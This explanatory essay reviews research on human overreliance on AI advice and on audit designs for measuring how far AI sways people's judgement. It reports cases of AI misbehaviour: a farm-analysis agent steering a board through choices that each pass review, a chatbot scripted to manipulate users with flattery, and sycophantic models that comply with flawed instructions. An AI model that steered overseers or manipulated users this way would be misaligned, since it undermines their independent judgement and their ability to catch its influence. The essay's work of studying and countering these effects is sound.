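Many rules for high-risk AI rely on a person to keep control and make the final decision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer doesn't ensure reliable oversight, and that today's agents lack the features people would need to check them well. Oversight is even harder when each of an agent's choices is defensible, because the agent could steer a board toward one policy without proposing a step that a reviewer would reject. The farm agent's advice on the four analytical choices seems to have worked this way.

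The analysts in the trial arguably had few errors to catch, since both options were sound. Someone who accepts a sound measure without argument might still reject an unsound one, just as an editor who lets a writer choose between two good titles may still correct a false date. The trial therefore doesn't show that experts have stopped looking for errors.

But checking for errors wouldn't reveal this kind of steering, because each step would pass. Miao and colleagues worry that agents make it easy to try many analyses and report a convenient one, and hard for anyone else to detect that this happened. Whether the farm result is alarming depends on what the overseer is responsible for. An overseer responsible for correct calculations may have done the job well, while one responsible for deciding what the board should value had mostly let the agent decide.

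### What repeated use does

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show whether people defer more or less as they get used to an AI.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this over hundreds of quick decisions. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. The faces were blends of sad and happy expressions, so each set had a right answer, and exactly half of the sets were more sad. Fifty people working alone judged 53% of the sets to be more sad. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as more sad.

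New participants first judged 150 sets alone and called 50% of them sad. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers also changed, even though they gave each one before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share they called sad rose from 51% in the first block with the network to 61% in the last, about three-quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's 65%. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise.

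After hundreds of suggestions, the AI may already have influenced a person's first answer. Measures that treat that answer as the person's own view, such as the weight of advice, would then miss part of the AI's effect.

The network exaggerated people's bias because their answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels but changed 3% of them to "sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias toward "sad", it labeled every set of faces "sad". The faces didn't predict the random labels, so the network matched the most labels by always choosing the more common one. Labels for ambiguous remarks are also inconsistent, so a model trained on them might turn annotators' slight preference for one label into a strong one, though a language model might not behave like this image classifier.

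Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a longer trial could measure. They define these effects for outcomes such as patients' health, but the definitions also work for labels. Suppose annotators who have never seen AI suggestions give a certain label to 40% of remarks, while others on their first day with suggestions give it to 60%. Annotators who have had suggestions for a month give it to 75%, and they give it to 50% if they then lose the suggestions.

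The immediate effect of the suggestions is 20 percentage points (60 − 40). The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to them, is another 15 (75 − 60). Together, the two effects make up the 35-point gap between people who have always had the suggestions and people who never have. The skilling effect is the 10 points that remain after the suggestions stop (50 − 40). The rise in first answers in the faces experiment resembles a skilling effect, although participants knew they would see the network's answer next. Mitchell and colleagues fear a harmful skilling effect, in which long-term AI users lose the skills they need to oversee it.

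Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by giving some people the AI throughout a trial, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

The simulations cover three ways reliance on the AI might change with repeated use. People may follow the AI more and more, start ignoring its alerts, or gradually learn when to trust it, which requires finding out when it was wrong. The clinicians reading heart traces got that information after every case, but someone labelling ambiguous remarks may never get it. Repeated use could make that person more deferential or more dismissive, but it offers little help in telling good suggestions from bad ones.

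## Designing decision support when errors cannot be verified

Most remedies for overreliance try to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but there may be none to catch when someone labels an ambiguous remark or chooses between two sound methods. In such cases, a useful remedy has to help people form their own view, show them the alternatives, or help an organisation measure how far the AI has influenced its staff's judgements.

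### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation and gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs as early examples.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of forcing with AI. Its 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions of the software, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing versions, they either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked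 to see it.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on meals where the AI was wrong, and forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that it also made people follow fewer right suggestions. The figures imply that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. Forcing would therefore break even with an AI that is right about 79% of the time, and lower accuracy with a better one. The break-even point is uncertain because the 5-point loss is a rough estimate.

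Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the average differences were small. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity and the others 2.64. Their wish to use the system often averaged 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the others. Only the difference in complexity was statistically significant.

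*AI Watchdog* (2026), a later experiment, detected no benefit from requiring extra effort from users. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example with flattery. Without protection, people went along with 71.7% of the choices it steered them toward. Brief warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. Warnings that also required a written reply had no detectable effect, though with 30 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest one. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing such effort may worsen automation bias in some settings.

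Software can withhold its suggestion until people have made their own decision, even when nobody can verify the right answer. But this may not protect their judgement much. In the farm trial, analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other. In interpretive work, the first answer may be most useful as a record that lets the person and the organisation see that a switch happened.

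### Confidence scores and accuracy feedback

An AI's confidence score of 80% is accurate if about 80% of the answers with that score are right. Without an answer key, nobody can check this or give users feedback on their accuracy.

A confidence score may not help much, even with a key. One version of the meal software displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. The wording may matter more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong. Emphasising the risk of error reduced the AI's influence more than emphasising its accuracy did, although "wrong 20% of the time" and "right 80% of the time" give the same information. Designers need a measured error rate to use either message.

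A hospital can measure an AI's error rate on heart traces or mammograms once it knows the outcomes. A team labelling community remarks cannot, but it can measure how often people disagree. Telling users that "twelve of 20 unassisted readers called this review positive" shows them that the label is contested, whereas "60% confident" suggests there is a right answer that the AI might have missed. The count could pull people who are still labelling toward the majority, so it is more useful to those who will use the finished labels.

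### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

AI abstention means a system withholds advice in some cases, usually those where the advice is likely to be poor. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them sound. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. Some got advice every time, while the others saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions.

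Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 38.2% of that advice if the AI had always advised them earlier, and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Everyone else accepted 73.4% and 68.1%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often the self-rated experts accepted advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who got constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing repeated recommendations is tiring and that the abstentions gave people a rest, but by their own estimate this explains only about 2 percentage points of the difference.

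The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. But the researchers told participants that the AI gave advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, when they had actually chosen at random when it would abstain. Abstentions unrelated to the quality of the advice therefore made self-rated experts more receptive to it. If the later advice had been bad, their greater receptiveness would have increased overreliance.

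The more obvious benefit of abstention is that people have no suggestion to follow on the items where the AI abstains. If the AI in the film experiments had abstained from describing the turtle, more participants would probably have admitted that they didn't know.

The difficulty with interpretive items is deciding when to withhold a suggestion. Disagreement among people who have labelled similar items without AI would be a better reason to do so than differences between the model's answers over several runs. A model can answer consistently even when a question has more than one good answer, as the farm agent did when it nearly always chose the same options on questions that had two.

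### Showing more than one defensible answer

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing for still explaining only the AI's recommendation. Someone who doubts the recommendation gets no help with the other options. The paper proposes software that helps people examine competing hypotheses. For the remark about Phipps, such software might list "useful resources", "the role of community organisations" and "no label", and quote the words that support each.

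According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that agents could give the best argument for every option. This needs no answer key, but their trial didn't test it. *AI Watchdog* hints that it might work. People went along with the chatbot least often, 29.3% of the time, when it promoted one brand over another, and the researchers suggest that naming both alternatives may have made the steering easier to scrutinise. But this compares different kinds of decision, and people may find brand promotion easier to resist.

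An AI that presents both sides can still favour one by putting it first or arguing it better. Designers can randomise the order and ask people who hold each view whether the AI has stated their case fairly. They also have to check for missing options. For example, some topics were missing from the list GPT-4 proposed to the policy experts.

Presenting arguments for both sides could do harm on factual questions, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer would make it more plausible. For these questions, people need evidence they can compare with the answer, such as the passages that worked better than explanations in the news-article experiment. Software therefore has to treat factual and interpretive questions differently, which requires someone to sort them.

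### Asking for the person's view first

KIberblick reports that the trial's researchers also suggested having an agent ask what the user thinks before giving its own view. This resembles having the user decide first, except that the AI learns the user's answer and may adapt to it, as the chatbot in the donation study seems to have done. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested how four leading models responded to a manager's flawed instructions. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to comply.

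The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* warns that an adviser catering to people's preferences can become an echo chamber. A user could state a hasty opinion, hear a good argument for it and become more confident in it.

The software could avoid this by saving the person's answer where the AI can't read it, getting the AI's answer, and then showing both together. People can do much the same without special software by writing down which way they lean before they write the prompt, as KIberblick advises.

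Some people have no initial preference to write down, and this may have been true of many of the farm analysts. Making them pick a measure of productivity would have given them an arbitrary answer to defend. A better question would be whether the cooperative is short of land or short of money, because the answer is relevant to the choice and the board could have provided it.

Settling analytic choices before the AI starts can reduce its influence on the conclusion. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical evidence of a harmful effect, but the exposure was described differently. They always concluded that the exposure was harmful when it was described as alcohol, but did so much less often when they had less reason to expect harm. With neutral instructions, the gap was 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 when the instructions told agents to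 estimate the exposure's total effect on disease. It fell to 54, still more than half the original gap, when the instructions also identified follow-up visits and medication use as variables measured after the exposure. An analyst estimating the total effect shouldn't adjust for such variables. Users can give instructions like these without knowing the right answer, but they have to know which choices matter.

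### Keeping some items unassisted

The simplest way for an organisation to measure how much an AI changes its staff's decisions is to withhold the AI's suggestions from a random share of the work.

Suppose a team has 1,000 remarks to label. An AI labels them all, but the software hides its labels on 200 remarks picked at random. One annotator then chooses the main theme of each remark, with these invented results:

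| | AI's label hidden (200 remarks) | AI's label shown (800 remarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's label matches the AI's | 120 (60%) | 640 (80%) |
| Annotator chooses "Employers" | 20 (10%) | 144 (18%) |

Agreement with the AI is 20 percentage points higher when annotators can see its label, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 27. If seeing the label had no effect, chance would produce a gap of more than 8 points in either direction about one time in 20. A check of this size would detect a true shift of 11 points about four times in five, but would usually miss one of 5 points.

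The second row shows how this could affect the findings. At the unassisted rate, annotators would have given the label "Employers" to 80 of the 800 remarks. They gave it to 144, so the suggestions seem to have added about 64, though the true figure could be from about 25 to 100.

A gap in agreement of more than 8 points would be a reasonable trigger to investigate. It would mean the AI had probably changed the labels, but not necessarily made them worse. The team could mix assisted and unassisted labels and ask new readers, who don't know which are which, whether each label is defensible. If they find the extra "Employers" labels defensible as often as the others, the AI may have pointed out a theme that people had missed.

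A smaller shift should also cause concern if it changes a conclusion. The team could decide in advance not to rely on the assisted labels alone if a main finding, such as which theme is most common, differs clearly in the unassisted sample. It should choose those findings beforehand, because among 20 labels, at least one will often appear to shift by chance alone.

These margins assume that the labels are independent. With only four or five annotators, one person's habits could affect hundreds of labels, and the result would be less certain.

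The unassisted labels also have to be free of the AI's earlier influence. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked without it. If annotators alternate between working with and without suggestions, the measured shift in their labels could therefore be too small. It is safest to randomly assign some people to work with suggestions and others to work without them. If the team is too small for that, its members can label the 200 items without suggestions first, although some of the difference may then come from practice.

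Labeling short texts without AI takes fairly little time. Crowdworkers in the New York study averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without it, and at that rate 200 excerpts would take three hours. The same 200 labels can also be used to test the AI more fairly, because labels the AI has influenced inflate its F1 scores. Labeling the excerpts also gives staff practice in working without AI, which may help prevent the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

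### Randomising the suggestion on a sample

An organisation can run a small version of the farm trial to separate the AI's influence from the merits of its labels. The team picks 100 remarks for which it has agreed that either of two labels is defensible, then flips a coin for each one to decide which label the software suggests.

Suppose annotators choose the first label on 34 of the 50 remarks where the software suggests it, and on 21 of the 50 where the software suggests the second. The gap is 26 percentage points (68% minus 42%), with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. A test of this size can detect strong deference but can't measure it precisely. Repeating the test every few months and combining the results would give a more precise estimate.

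About half of the audited remarks will carry suggestions that the AI wouldn't normally have made, so the team should have those remarks relabelled without suggestions before using them. Staff should know that audits take place, but not which items are audited. A hospital shouldn't run these audits on live patients, but it could use old cases.

The method suits choices between fixed options. For drafted text, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measuring AI influence by how similar a person's writing is to the AI's. This measure also needs a baseline of writing done without AI, because people writing about the same subject use some of the same phrases anyway.

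### Recording who proposed each choice

For important decisions, a team can log which options it considered, who first proposed the chosen one, and why the team chose it. KIberblick recommends recording which alternatives the agent suggested and which the person examined. According to *From More to Better*, keeping the rationale lets an organisation audit and improve how it makes such choices. With such a log, the farm board might have seen that the agent proposed yield per hectare and that the analyst hadn't compared it with yield per unit of cost.

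The software should use the transcript to fill in who proposed the option, since few of the farm analysts mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Even an accurate log can't show what a person would have chosen alone, but a reviewer can use it to decide where to look and perhaps which analyses to rerun with the other option.

Many organisations ask for reasons only from staff who overrule the AI, which makes accepting its advice easier. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas Smith argues that when a machine's advice is reliably better than a person's own judgement, following it is often rational each time, but that rules requiring reasons only for overruling it may gradually erode the abilities that human control depends on. Asking for a short reason whether staff accept or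 overrule the advice would remove the imbalance. To limit paperwork, an organisation could ask only about decisions that need a person's own judgement. KIberblick advises teams to identify those decisions and set aside time for them.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also change how the assistant behaves. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Claude should also be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold and help people reason for themselves. Anthropic rules out false balance too, so Claude should speak plainly when the evidence is clear.

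OpenAI takes a similar position in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public rules for its models' behaviour. The assistant shouldn't steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or leaving out relevant viewpoints. Where a topic has several significant perspectives, it should describe them fairly. It also shouldn't flatter users or simply agree with them.

Both companies' rules are better suited to disputes about politics or ethics than to a choice between two measures of productivity. A coding agent may treat that choice as a technical detail, settle it the same way every time and never mention the alternative. This would push many analyses in the same direction, even though the agent would have no agenda in the ordinary sense.

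Studies of extreme cases won't reveal how an AI's sensible default influences an analyst who accepts it. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could fundamentally compromise a person's independent judgement, and found severe potential for this in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations. Accepting a sensible default would fall far below the threshold for severe potential.

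An assistant that never recommended anything would avoid some of this influence, but it would also be considerably less helpful. People in the meal experiment did better with AI than without it, and so did the clinicians reading heart traces. Even on interpretive questions, a user may have good reason to want a recommendation, such as having only ten minutes or not knowing the field.

A coding agent can't avoid choosing a measure of productivity either, because its code has to use one. If it declines to recommend a measure, it may choose one without saying so. It would be more useful for the agent to state its choice, name the main alternative and report how much the result depends on which is used. For instance, it could report that the service raises yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%, and that it would use the first measure if land is scarce. The board would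 get a recommendation and also learn that its decision depends on the measure.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias", particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

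The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety laws.

Article 14 doesn't set a limit on deference or require anyone to measure it. A provider could try to meet the part about automation bias with training and warnings, but awareness may not change behaviour. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, brief warnings reduced compliance without increasing people's reported awareness of manipulation. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more of the manipulative messages but were no less likely to go along with them. A sample of decisions made without AI assistance would give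 a provider or its customers better evidence of whether their safeguards work.

The article also covers only high-risk systems. It would probably not cover an agent that helps analysts evaluate a voluntary farm advice service or one that labels community conversations, even if a government later based policy on the results.
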